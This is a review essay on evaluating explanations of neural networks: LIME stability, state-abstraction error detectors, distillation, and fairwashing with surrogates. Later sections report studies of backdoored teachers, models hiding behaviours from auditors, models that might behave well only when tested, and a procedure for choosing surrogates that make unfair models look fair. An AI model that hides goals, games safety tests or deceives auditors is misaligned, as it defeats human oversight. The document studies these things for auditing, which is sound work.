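$$\left|f(x) - f(x_0) - \nabla f(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0)\right| \le \delta r$$

Suppose a risk score is 0.4, its slope for one feature is 0.2, and the slope changes by at most 0.05 within a distance of 1. Raising the feature by 1 must then give a score between 0.55 and 0.65. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a result of this kind. The 2019 paper on max-sensitivity shows that smoothing can make an explanation both more stable and more faithful. Neither result helps if the original explanation was unrelated to the network.

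### Stable explanations from LIME

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured the stability and fidelity of LIME on eight datasets, using a neural network as the target. These are some of their results for LIME's usual linear surrogate and for their own, more flexible neural decision tree:

| Dataset | Linear, stability | Linear, fidelity | Neural tree, stability | Neural tree, fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
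| California Housing | 0.999 | 0.297 | 0.973 | 0.960 |
| Wine | 0.999 | 0.321 | 0.998 | 0.518 |
| Diabetes | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Digits | 0.980 | 0.243 | 0.816 | 0.577 |
| Ames Housing | 0.998 | 0.865 | 0.990 | 0.713 |

The linear surrogate was more stable on all eight datasets but less faithful on seven, so someone choosing between the two surrogates by stability would have picked the less faithful one on those seven. Stability also doesn't show which datasets the linear surrogate is faithful on, since its stability was 0.999 on three datasets where its fidelity ranged from 0.297 to 0.886.

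Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute near-perfect stability to inflexible surrogates. They also suggest that some variation between runs is useful because it raises the chance of finding a very faithful explanation. This seems to overstate the benefit, since a user who runs LIME once can't tell whether that explanation is more faithful than most. A user who runs it several times, however, could keep the explanation with the highest R-squared.

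High stability doesn't show that a surrogate fits well. With enough samples, every LIME run converges on the best linear fit, even when that fit is poor. Some researchers still treat stability as evidence of a good fit. For example, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a paper on energy systems, runs LIME ten times per input and interprets a stability near 1 to mean that the surrogate "has found a local linear approximation that works well".

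*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) proposes a "credibility index" that scores the stability of explanations in business software. The index gives more weight to changes among the top-ranked features, which is sensible because users mostly read those. LIME explanations of random forests scored 0.829 on data about telephone customers and 0.745 on data about staff turnover. But the index only measures how much explanations vary, so a high score is not evidence that the model relies on the top-ranked features.

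Repeated runs also use the same sampling method, so comparing them can't show whether a different method would give a different explanation. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compares six ways of generating LIME's variants for 250 predictions on census data. Switching from a method that resamples the features jointly to LIME's own method changed the top-ranked feature in 90% of cases. LIME's own method also produced worse surrogates, with an average squared error on held-out data of 0.017, compared with 0.006 for joint resampling.

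One possible reason is that LIME generates variants that describe implausible people. An anomaly detector flagged 36% of LIME's variants, compared with 4% of the jointly sampled ones. The two methods also differ in how far they move from the original input, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Still, two analysts using different sampling methods could each get a stability near 1 and name different features as the most important.

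Low stability across repeated runs is a good reason to distrust a single explanation, but high stability is a much weaker reason to trust one. Finding the same features again after retraining a sparse autoencoder is similarly weak evidence for trusting those features.

### How to build a state abstraction

Granularity matters most for state abstractions, because their builders have to decide how many states to use. They usually work like this:

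1. Run the network on sample inputs and record its internal activations at each step, such as each word of an answer.
2. Reduce each record from thousands of numbers to a few by keeping the directions in which the records vary most.
3. Divide the records into states. A grid cuts each direction into equal intervals, while clustering groups records that lie close together.
4. Count how often the network moves from each state to each other state, and convert the counts into probabilities.
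5. Give each state a risk value, such as the share of its records that came from false answers.
6. Follow the network through these states on a new input, and raise an alarm if the path is risky or unusual.

Suppose an abstraction of a language model has four states. If the model left state A 200 times in the sample and went to state B on 80 of those occasions, the probability of that move is 40%.

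| State | Risk value | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C | Next is D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 0.2 | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| C | 0.7 | 5% | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| D | 0.9 | 0% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

An engineer can then score new answers by the average risk of their states or by the average probability of their moves. Suppose the alarm goes off when the average risk is above 0.5 or the average probability is below 0.2:

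| Path | Average risk | Average probability of a move | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, A, B | 0.15 | 0.37 | No alarm |
| A, C, D, D | 0.65 | 0.40 | Alarm for risk |
| A, C, A, C | 0.40 | 0.08 | Alarm for an unusual path |

The average risk ignores the order of the states, so the transition counts from step 4 matter only for the other score.

### Too few states and too many

An abstraction with one state gives every input the same risk value, so its ROC AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If every recorded step has its own state, most new inputs land in states with no records, and the detector again does no better than guessing. A useful number of states must lie between these extremes.

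Adding states separates more cases but leaves fewer examples in each state. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 recorded steps, 20% of them from false answers. With 100 states, each state's risk value is estimated from about 100 steps and has a typical error of at least 0.04. With 5,000 states, each value is estimated from about two steps, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

Grid abstractions of this kind come from software testing. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) applied one to a speech recognition network. It altered recordings, for example by adding background noise or changing the volume, and kept the altered versions that took the network into new states. *DeepStellar* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to detecting adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a chosen error.

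In one of their tests, the attacked recordings made the network transcribe a command that the speaker never gave. To detect this, they had a text-to-speech program read the transcript aloud. The detector then used the Jaccard coefficient to measure how much the states visited on the original recording overlapped with those visited on the reading. Unlike an ordinary recording, an adversarial one should not resemble a clear reading of its own transcript.

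Du and colleagues tried 13 grids, including these:

| Directions kept | Intervals in each | States found in training data | ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 26 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 5 | 107 | 0.694 |
| 3 | 10 | 595 | 0.893 |
| 3 | 20 | 3,811 | 0.853 |
| 3 | 40 | 26,154 | 0.505 |
| 6 | 10 | 65,550 | 0.758 |
| 3 | 80 | 183,724 | 0.500 |

Nearly all recordings probably visited the same states when there were 26, and they probably shared hardly any when there were 183,724. But the number of states isn't the only factor. The six-direction grid had more than twice as many states as the grid with 26,154 and did much better, perhaps because its wider intervals let similar recordings share states.

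The best grid also depends on the task. For a network that reads handwritten digits, the grid with 80 intervals in each of three directions scored best on three kinds of attack, at 0.93 to 0.97. For speech, the same grid was no better than guessing.

Coverage, another common score for abstractions, can also mislead. It measures the share of states or transitions from the training data that a set of tests also reaches. Du and colleagues ran several search strategies for six hours each to find digit images that the network misread:

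| Search strategy | Transitions covered | Misread images found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look for new states | 53% | 87,596 |
| Look for new transitions | 96% | 41,614 |
| Random changes | 74% | 2,219 |
| Activate new neurons (an older tool, DeepTest) | 26% | 300 |

The search for new states found about twice as many errors as the search for new transitions, even though it covered far fewer transitions. Random changes also covered more transitions than the search for new states, but found only about a fortieth as many errors. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) cites a similar result, that raising neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that tests activate, has no strong or positive correlation with finding more defects.

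Some researchers instead choose the number of states by setting a target. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) adds states until the abstraction reaches a fidelity that the user requests. On real datasets, its abstractions averaged over 90% fidelity, compared with below 60% for an earlier method. Golshanrad and Faghih adjust the number of states using scores that include how well each state separates the network's output labels. A predictor built on their abstraction identified the network's errors with a ROC AUC above 0.8.

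### Twelve quality scores for language models

*LUNA* is the most direct test of whether quality scores predict usefulness. It dates from 2023 and covers three language models that are small and weak by 2026 standards: Alpaca-7b, Llama2-7b and CodeLlama-13b. Its researchers built abstractions with 180 combinations of settings and calculated 12 quality scores for them. They then checked how well the abstractions detected three kinds of trouble:

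- Unusual inputs were film review sentences rewritten in another style, such as Shakespearean English.
- Adversarial inputs came from a public collection of sentences with altered words.
- False outputs included wrong answers to questions, programs that failed their tests and bad summaries of code.

Other language models judged the answers and the code summaries, so some of the labels may be wrong.

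| Detection task | Language model | Average ROC AUC | Best ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unusual inputs | Alpaca | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Unusual inputs | Llama2 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Faulty programs (HumanEval) | CodeLlama | 0.69 | 0.90 |
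| Faulty programs (MBPP) | CodeLlama | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Bad summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Bad summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Average detection was weak. Suppose the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator can tolerate false alarms on 5% of true answers. A detector with a ROC AUC of 0.70 would then catch only about 18% of false answers, and one with an AUC of 0.90 would catch about 57%.

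The averages are hard to interpret because they include only the settings that passed a significance test, which were 20% to 64% of the total, depending on the task. The test checked whether the probabilities of moves differed between normal and abnormal inputs. On the other hand, 135 of the 180 settings used a hidden Markov model, which fits a second layer of states on top of the first. None of these was among the five best for any task, so a sensible user would avoid them and probably beat the average. The best results are too optimistic because the researchers picked them by their test scores.

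For each task, they also calculated the correlation between each quality score and ROC AUC across the settings:

| Quality score | What it measures | Correlation with ROC AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compactness | Abstract states per concrete state | −0.38 to 0.48 |
| Coverage | Test states or transitions absent from the training data | −0.33 to 0.42 |
| Sensitivity | Concrete states that change group after a small disturbance | −0.09 to 0.20 |
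| Sink states | States the chain never leaves | −0.20 to 0.64 |
| Transition entropy | Balance between predictable and random moves | −0.44 to 0.56 |
| Perplexity | Difference in predictability between normal and abnormal inputs | −0.08 to 0.90 |
| Preciseness | Match between the values of states and of test cases | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Value entropy | Randomness of the state values | −0.59 to 0.97 |
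| Surprise | How much the value of one state changes expectations about another | −0.23 to 0.88 |
| Instant value trend | How close the values come to the right label at any step | −0.57 to −0.03 |
| Several-step value trend | The same over several steps in a row | −0.75 to 0.60 |
| Derivative trend | How steadily the values rise or fall | −0.65 to 0.48 |

Sensitivity, the closest of these measures to a stability score, was almost useless as a predictor. Even its highest correlation, 0.20, accounts for only 4% of the variation in detection. Compactness, the granularity score, correlated positively on some tasks and negatively on others, so it gives no general rule for choosing an abstraction.

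The number of states can still matter. These correlations measure how well a straight line fits, so they can be near zero even when a score matters a great deal, if its best value is in the middle. The effect of granularity is a curve of this kind. When the researchers varied only the number of clusters, detection improved quickly at first, peaked at around 1,000 states and then declined. With grids, detection rose to a peak and then fell to 0.5.

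Very different abstractions can also work similarly well. For unusual inputs to Llama2, a clustering with 200 states scored 0.85, while grids of 3,375 and about 760,000 cells both scored 0.83. The best abstraction for adversarial inputs to Alpaca was a grid with over a hundred billion cells, most of them empty. A better measure of a grid's granularity might therefore be the number of recorded steps in a typical occupied cell.

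### Why preciseness predicted detection so well

Preciseness was the only score with a strong correlation on every task, but for false outputs it uses the same labels as the detection test. *LUNA* defines it as an average over test cases:

$$\text{mean}\left\{\theta(\tau) - E\left[\bar\theta(\bar\tau)\right]\right\}$$

Here $\theta(\tau)$ is the value of a test case, and $\bar\theta(\bar\tau)$ is the value of the abstract states it passes through. When the task is to detect false answers, $\theta$ is the label that marks an answer as true or false. Preciseness then measures how closely the state values match the labels, and ROC AUC measures how well the state values separate true answers from false ones, so the two measures are almost bound to be highly correlated. For Llama2's answers and the HumanEval programs, preciseness ranked the abstractions in the same order as ROC AUC.

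(The formula as written is an average error, which should shrink as an abstraction improves. Since the paper treats higher preciseness as better, the researchers must have reversed or rescaled it.)

For unusual and adversarial inputs, the values are transition probabilities instead of truth labels. The paper doesn't explain how preciseness uses the labels for these inputs, so it is unclear whether those correlations, which range from 0.92 to 0.98, are circular too.

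Perplexity has a similar problem. *LUNA* lists it among the scores that don't depend on the task, but calculates it by comparing normal inputs with abnormal ones, which requires labels. This may be why it predicted detection better than the other scores in that group. The two value trends also use labels.

The researchers suggest choosing an abstraction for detecting false outputs by combining preciseness, value entropy, compactness and perplexity. On all four coding tasks, this combination picked an abstraction with the best ROC AUC. But they selected these four scores because they correlated with detection on the same tasks, and preciseness depends on the test labels. A fair test would choose the abstraction using one set of labelled cases and evaluate it on another. Anyone with spare labelled cases could also calculate ROC AUC on them directly, and then preciseness would add little.

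Some of the published numbers are also unreliable. One value of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that must lie between −1 and 1, is −1.23. The recommended abstraction for adversarial inputs to Llama2 has a ROC AUC of 0.85 in one table, but the best result in the other tables is 0.80. The paper also describes a score of 0.65 as one of the five best for a task on which the fifth best was 0.68. These errors don't change the general pattern, but they are a reason not to rely much on small differences.

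### Statistical checks and newer detectors

Most state abstractions are based on Markov chains, which assume that the next state depends only on the current one. None of the 12 scores tests this assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests it for AI agents with a method called TraceToChain. The method groups an agent's recorded steps, such as planning, calling a tool or retrying, into states and fits a chain that ends in success or failure. It rejects any chain that fails either of two checks.

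One check compares how long successful runs took with how long the chain predicts. The other compares the chain with a version that remembers the last two states instead of one:

$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2 - \ell_1) + 2(k_2 - k_1)$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the simple and longer-memory versions, which measure how well each fits, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their parameter counts. The simple chain passes if the result is positive. If the longer memory adds 80 parameters and raises the log-likelihood by 50, the result is −100 + 160 = 60 and the simple chain passes. If it raises the log-likelihood by 500 instead, the result is −1000 + 160 = −840 and the simple chain fails.

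The researchers tested the checks on artificial runs. When the runs came from a true Markov chain, all 30 sets passed. When each step depended on the previous two, the timing check alone rejected none of the 15 sets, while the memory check rejected all of them. A chain can therefore predict how long an agent takes to succeed but misrepresent the steps it takes to get there.

An abstraction that passes the memory check may still be useless for detection. If an engineer assigned each step to one of four states at random, the abstraction would pass because earlier states would have no influence on later ones, but the states would carry no information about the agent. The method has so far been tested only on controlled data, not on raw runs from SWE-bench or τ-bench, two common benchmarks for agents.

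Other recent detectors use a language model's activations without dividing them into states, so nobody has to choose a number of states. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) trains a small classifier on the activations to detect false answers, attempts to bypass safety training, and hidden backdoors. *D-Score* (2026) needs no trained classifier and calculates a single number from the path the activations take as the model processes a text.

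It is also unclear how much any of these methods gains from looking inside the model. *LUNA* does not compare its results numerically with those of simpler detectors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from output information alone and then added the model's activations. This raised ROC AUC by about 0.004 on open-ended answers and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. A state abstraction discards much of the detail in the activations, so it would probably add less.

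## Does a closer student make a better stand-in?

In distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Companies mostly use it to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one, so they only need the student to give good answers. A researcher who tests a student to learn about its teacher also needs the student to repeat the teacher's mistakes. The two aims can conflict, because a student that matched its teacher perfectly could never outperform it.

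For one input, let $z_t$ and $z_s$ be the teacher's and student's scores for each possible answer, and let $\sigma$ turn scores into probabilities. The usual loss, which the student's training tries to minimise, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \sum_j y_j \log \sigma_j(z_s) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\,\tau^2 \sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_t}{\tau}\right) \log \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{z_s}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The first sum is smallest when the student gives the right answer, and the second when its probabilities match the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two sums. The temperature $\tau$ evens out the probabilities, so that the student also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. If a teacher's scores are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "car", raising $\tau$ from 1 to 4 lowers the probability of "cat" from 87% to 51% and raises that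 of "car" from 2% to 19%.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained students only on the teacher's outputs ($\alpha = 0$). On handwritten digits, a student with the same design as its small teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images. With a larger network and CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student again had the same design as its teacher and could in principle have copied it exactly. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best agreement was 86%.

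Even these figures overstate how much the students learned from their particular teachers. Two independent models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of inputs, because both are usually right. As a control, Stanton and colleagues trained students on a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as its own students did.

They then tested possible causes of the poor match:

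| Possible cause | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student is too small | Use larger students | Very little effect |
| The problem is specific to one network or dataset | Try another design, a larger image set and film reviews | Similar results |
| The student sees too few examples | Add altered, synthetic or fresh images | At most 86% agreement |
| Training fails to find a match | Measure agreement on the training images | As low as 60% with heavily altered images |
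| Training is too short | Train for 5,000 rounds instead of 300 | 83% agreement on training images instead of 79% |
| The student starts in the wrong place | Start from the teacher's own initial weights | 77% agreement, the same as from random weights |

The students didn't match their teachers even on the data they trained on, so the main cause of the mismatch was optimisation. Starting the student from a mixture of 37.5% the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random weights did raise agreement to nearly 100%. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, training settled on a worse solution. Someone who distils a closed model can't use this method, because it requires the teacher's weights.

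Students that matched their teacher less closely were sometimes more accurate. When teacher and student had the same design, a student trained on a small dataset was more accurate than its teacher. Adding synthetic images increased the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy towards the teacher's. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together, probably because the ensemble was much better than a single network.

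### Agreement and performance

Two studies from 2025 reach apparently opposite conclusions about whether closer students perform better. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled Qwen and Llama language models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On the 14 tasks where they could compare final answers, the rank correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance ranged from −0.63 to 0.21. Only two correlations were statistically significant, and both were negative (−0.63 and −0.37, on arithmetic word problems). Students whose written reasoning resembled the teacher's did no better either.

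The teacher still mattered. When Ramesh and colleagues added heavy noise to the teacher's scores, one small student's maths performance fell from 56% to 6%.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students with the same design and data, one distilled from the teacher's outputs and the other trained on the true labels. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 data, the distilled student reached 60.8% accuracy and the label-trained one 35.4%. With all the data, they reached 76.5% and 74.4%. When distillation improved accuracy more, it also tended to increase agreement with the teacher more. Lanzillotta and colleagues call this correlation strong but give no coefficient.

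These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. A student that is right 35% of the time can agree with a teacher that is right 75% of the time on at most 60% of inputs. It can't agree much more often without also becoming more accurate, so agreement and accuracy tend to rise together when data are scarce. Once a student is about as accurate as its teacher, agreement can change a lot while accuracy stays the same.

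The correlations for language models also appear to pool students of different sizes. Size strongly affected how much a student gained from distillation (−0.66 in maths), so pooling could hide a relationship between that gain and agreement or create a false one.

The positive correlation may therefore show only that distilled students learned the task, not their teacher's peculiarities. Comparing each student with one distilled from a different teacher, as Stanton and colleagues did, would help distinguish these possibilities. A label-trained twin is a weaker control because it is much less accurate when data are scarce.

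When a student stands in for its teacher, shared errors matter more than overall agreement. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) measured shared errors across 4,189 image, sound and text models in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*. They counted a student's agreement with its teacher as transfer only if it exceeded that of two controls: an independently trained network, and a student whose "teacher" gave every class the same probability. Transfer was often marginal, and students of the uninformative teacher were frequently the most accurate. When transfer was substantial, agreement usually rose more on the teacher's wrong answers than on its right ones.

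Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety risk because students inherit their teachers' errors. But it helps anyone who wants to use a student to find its teacher's errors. Part of the difference between the gains on right and wrong answers may be a ceiling effect. If an independent network already agrees with 95% of the teacher's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, distillation can raise agreement by at most 5 percentage points on the right answers but by up to 60 on the wrong ones.

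The settings that make a student perform best may also be the wrong ones for imitating the teacher. Higher temperatures reduced transfer in this study. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that higher temperatures improved the student's accuracy on new images but lowered its agreement with the teacher on the training images.

### What happens to confidence

Many detectors flag answers that a model gives with low confidence. An engineer who studies a student to build such a detector for its teacher needs the student to match both the teacher's answers and its confidence. Suppose a teacher answers a medical question with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. A student that sees one sampled answer, "yes", may learn to give it almost every time. A detector that flags confidence below 70% would then flag the teacher's answer but not the student's.

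In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) found this narrowing when they distilled GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, into ten students using one sampled answer per biomedical question. But in a second experiment with 20 students, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, and small image classifiers largely kept their teachers' uncertainty.

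Training the student on five sampled answers per question, with a weighting that favours the less variable model, raised the R-squared between the teacher's and student's variability from 0.07 to 0.15. But a model fine-tuned without distillation also scored 0.15, so the student's variability was still a poor guide to the teacher's.

Distillation can also make a student's confidence more reliable than its teacher's. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), a student trained on blended images was better calibrated than its overconfident teacher. Someone who tested only the student would have missed the teacher's overconfidence. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration to smaller students as largely untested for AI agents, which take many steps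 in a row.

### The linearity score

A linear student can also imitate a network closely and still predict the true values less accurately. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines a network's linearity score as the R-squared between its outputs and those of the linear model that imitates it best. On medical insurance cost data, the score was 0.92. Against the true costs, however, this linear surrogate had an R-squared of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

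A linear surrogate was bound to lose the network's advantage here, because on the same data no linear model can beat the best linear fit. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits on the same data, then

$$R^2_{\text{direct}} - R^2_{\text{surrogate}} = \frac{E\left[e_{\text{lin}}(x)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = 0.11$$

where $e_{\text{lin}}$ is the part of the network's error that a linear model could predict. The network's whole error is only 0.13 on this scale, so a simple linear correction would raise its R-squared to 0.98. That seems unlikely. Differences between training and test data, or an imprecise fit, may explain part of the drop.

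The results for Californian house prices, which Eshbaugh presented at an ICLR workshop in April 2026, don't depend on this comparison. The network and surrogate learned from areas in the middle 80% of incomes, and Eshbaugh then tested them on the extremes as well:

| Income group | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
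| Middle 80% | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The linearity score was nearly the same for the middle and the top, but the network predicted prices better in the middle and the surrogate predicted them better at the top. The network's error rose sharply on incomes above those in its training data. The linearity score, like other fidelity scores, can't detect this increase. It is useful for learning what the network does, but choosing a model for expensive areas requires the true prices.

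### Clean students of compromised teachers

If a student model passes a safety test, its teacher may still have the behaviour the test is meant to find. Distillation may leave that behaviour out, especially if the teacher shows it only in rare situations.

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested this with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. They trained teachers from three model families to refuse any request containing the string "tq", then distilled each into a smaller model on 3,000 prompts. When none of the prompts contained the trigger, the students reacted to "tq" no differently than to other two-letter strings, so testing these students would not have revealed the teachers' backdoors.

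When 150 of the prompts did contain the trigger, many students learned to refuse, but often under different conditions from their teachers:

| Family and position of trigger in training | Teacher refuses: trigger | Teacher refuses: other strings | Student refuses: trigger | Student refuses: other strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, random | 96% | 51% | 16% | 19% |
| Qwen, at the end | 100% | 99% | 95% | 44% |
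| Llama, random | 100% | 38% | 47% | 28% |
| Llama, at the end | 100% | 71% | 97% | 6% |
| Gemma, random | 100% | 14% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma, at the end | 100% | 13% | 97% | 17% |

The trigger's position mattered too. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also refused 44% to 89% of requests with the trigger in the middle, but their students refused only 10% to 14% of such requests. An auditor who studied the student would think the teacher's backdoor was much narrower than it was.

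A student can also lack an ability that its teacher merely suppresses. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained small language models on English and Korean, then used standard "unlearning" methods to suppress the Korean. A little further training restored it, but when they distilled the suppressed models into fresh networks, the students relearned Korean much more slowly. An evaluator who tested only the student would wrongly conclude that the teacher's Korean was gone.

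Comparing outputs can't reveal this difference. Lee and colleagues also trained a model that knew Korean to copy one that had never seen it, until their outputs were almost identical. The copy still relearned Korean much faster than the other model learned it.

### Unsafe students of safer teachers

It is also risky to infer that a teacher is unsafe because its student is, since the teacher may be safer. Sumit and colleagues trained some students on the same prompts without any teacher, using the refusal as the answer to the 150 prompts with triggers and human-written answers for the rest. With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well as distilled students did. The backdoor came from the data, so replacing the teacher would not have removed it.

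Ordinary distillation can also weaken a student's defences. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on another model's reasoning raised the success rate of one type of attack from 7.9% to 58.6%. The same kind of training made two other models safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports notable safety failures in students, although only 3.1% of attacks had succeeded against their teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini.

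### Students that reveal what their teachers hide

Under the right conditions, a student can be easier to question than its teacher. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, distilled 14 of the secret-keeping AuditBench models into the original Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using answers to ordinary chat prompts. They then asked teachers and students questions such as what made them different from other assistants, with three levels of encouragement to be open:

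| Instructions | Teachers' answers that reveal the behaviour | Students' answers that reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | 4% | 16% |
| Asked to be honest | 7% | 40% |
| Asked directly | 22% | 65% |

The students' figures are the highest at any point in training, but Prasanna and colleagues found that using peak figures didn't explain the result. They also distilled a teacher with no hidden behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, its student gave a matching confession in at most 1.5% of answers, so distillation rarely produced false confessions. For the other two the rate was 16.5%, mostly because the direct question prompted the model to invent a goal.

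The behaviours seem to have passed through subtle patterns in the teachers' answers, an effect called subliminal learning. Removing every answer that openly showed the behaviour made no significant difference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. The choice of student mattered greatly here too. A Llama student with 8 billion parameters and a different base model from the teachers revealed the behaviour in only 18% of answers to direct questions, less often than the teachers themselves did. When a different training method had taught the teachers to hide their behaviour, their students revealed it in only 7% of answers.

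Failing a test is therefore much stronger evidence about a student's teacher than passing it. Suppose half of all teachers hide something, and testing their students flags 65% of these teachers and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If a student fails, the chance that its teacher hides something is 97%. If it passes, the chance is still 26%. With less suitable students, where the test flags only 18% of the teachers that hide something, a pass lowers the chance from 50% to just 46%.

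A student can even acquire its teacher's skills without the trait being studied. Prasanna and colleagues distilled a model that was better at maths than the student and had been instructed to love a certain animal. Students trained once on each of 16,000 examples named the animal 34% of the time. Students trained 16 times on each of 1,000 examples named it only 2% of the time, yet were just as good at maths. High agreement on maths problems would therefore have been weak evidence of whether the preference had transferred.

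An animal preference is a much simpler trait than a hidden goal, and the AuditBench models don't need any special skill to keep their behaviours hidden. Prasanna and colleagues are most worried about a teacher capable enough to recognise a safety test and behave well during it, but they could not test this case because no existing test model does this reliably.

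## Can equally faithful surrogates disagree about unfairness?

Two surrogates can match a network equally well and lead to opposite conclusions about whether it treats two groups alike. A surrogate simple enough to read usually differs from the network on some inputs, and its builder often has some choice about which ones. A company under investigation can use this choice to make its network look fairer than it is, a practice called fairwashing.

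Suppose a lender's network approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Surrogates A and B each reverse ten of the network's decisions in each group. Surrogate A reverses six approvals and four rejections among the men, and four approvals and six rejections among the women. Surrogate B reverses ten approvals among the men and ten rejections among the women.

| Model | Men approved | Women approved | Gap in points | Matches with the network, men | Matches with the network, women |
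| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 60 | 40 | 20 | | |
| Surrogate A | 58 | 42 | 16 | 90 | 90 |
| Surrogate B | 50 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Both surrogates have 90% fidelity, overall and within each group, but an auditor who saw only surrogate B would conclude that the lender approves men and women at the same rate.

Each reversed decision changes one group's approval rate by one divided by the size of that group, so it has the largest effect in the smaller group. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on a share $e$ of people, and the smaller group makes up a share $s$ of them, the surrogate's gap $d_g$ and the network's gap $d_f$ satisfy

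$$|d_g - d_f| \le \frac{e}{s}$$

With two equal groups and 90% fidelity, the surrogate's gap can be up to 20 points above or below the network's. If only 10% of applicants were women, a surrogate with 98% fidelity could hide a 20-point gap if all its disagreements with the network involved women. Disagreements can similarly be concentrated on dangerous inputs that make up a small share of the total. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to companies that falsify their answers to an auditor. In an audit of 400 people in two equal groups, changing two answers can reduce the measured gap by one point.

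### Searching for a surrogate that looks fair

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and automated the search. In its scenario, a group of people sue a company over its model's decisions and demand an explanation. The company replies with a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies gives the answer.

Aïvodji and colleagues measure the rule list's fidelity on this group in the usual way. Unfairness is the size of the gap in favourable decisions between two groups, which should be zero under a standard called demographic parity. The search works like this:

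1. Run the company's model on everyone in the suing group and record its decisions.
2. Find the rule list with the lowest value of $(1-\beta)\,m + \beta u + \lambda K$, where $m$ is the share of disagreements, $u$ is the unfairness and $K$ is the number of rules.
3. Forbid one of the conditions in that list and search again, until there are 50 rule lists.
4. Repeat with other values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$. Among the lists that are at most half as unfair as the model, pick the one with the highest fidelity.

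Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and two rule lists have the same length. One disagrees with the model on 5% of people and has a gap of 12 points, for a weighted total of 0.085. The other disagrees on 9% and has a gap of 5 points, for a total of 0.07, so the search ranks the less faithful list higher.

| Dataset | Model's gap | Rule list's gap | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult Income (sex) | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
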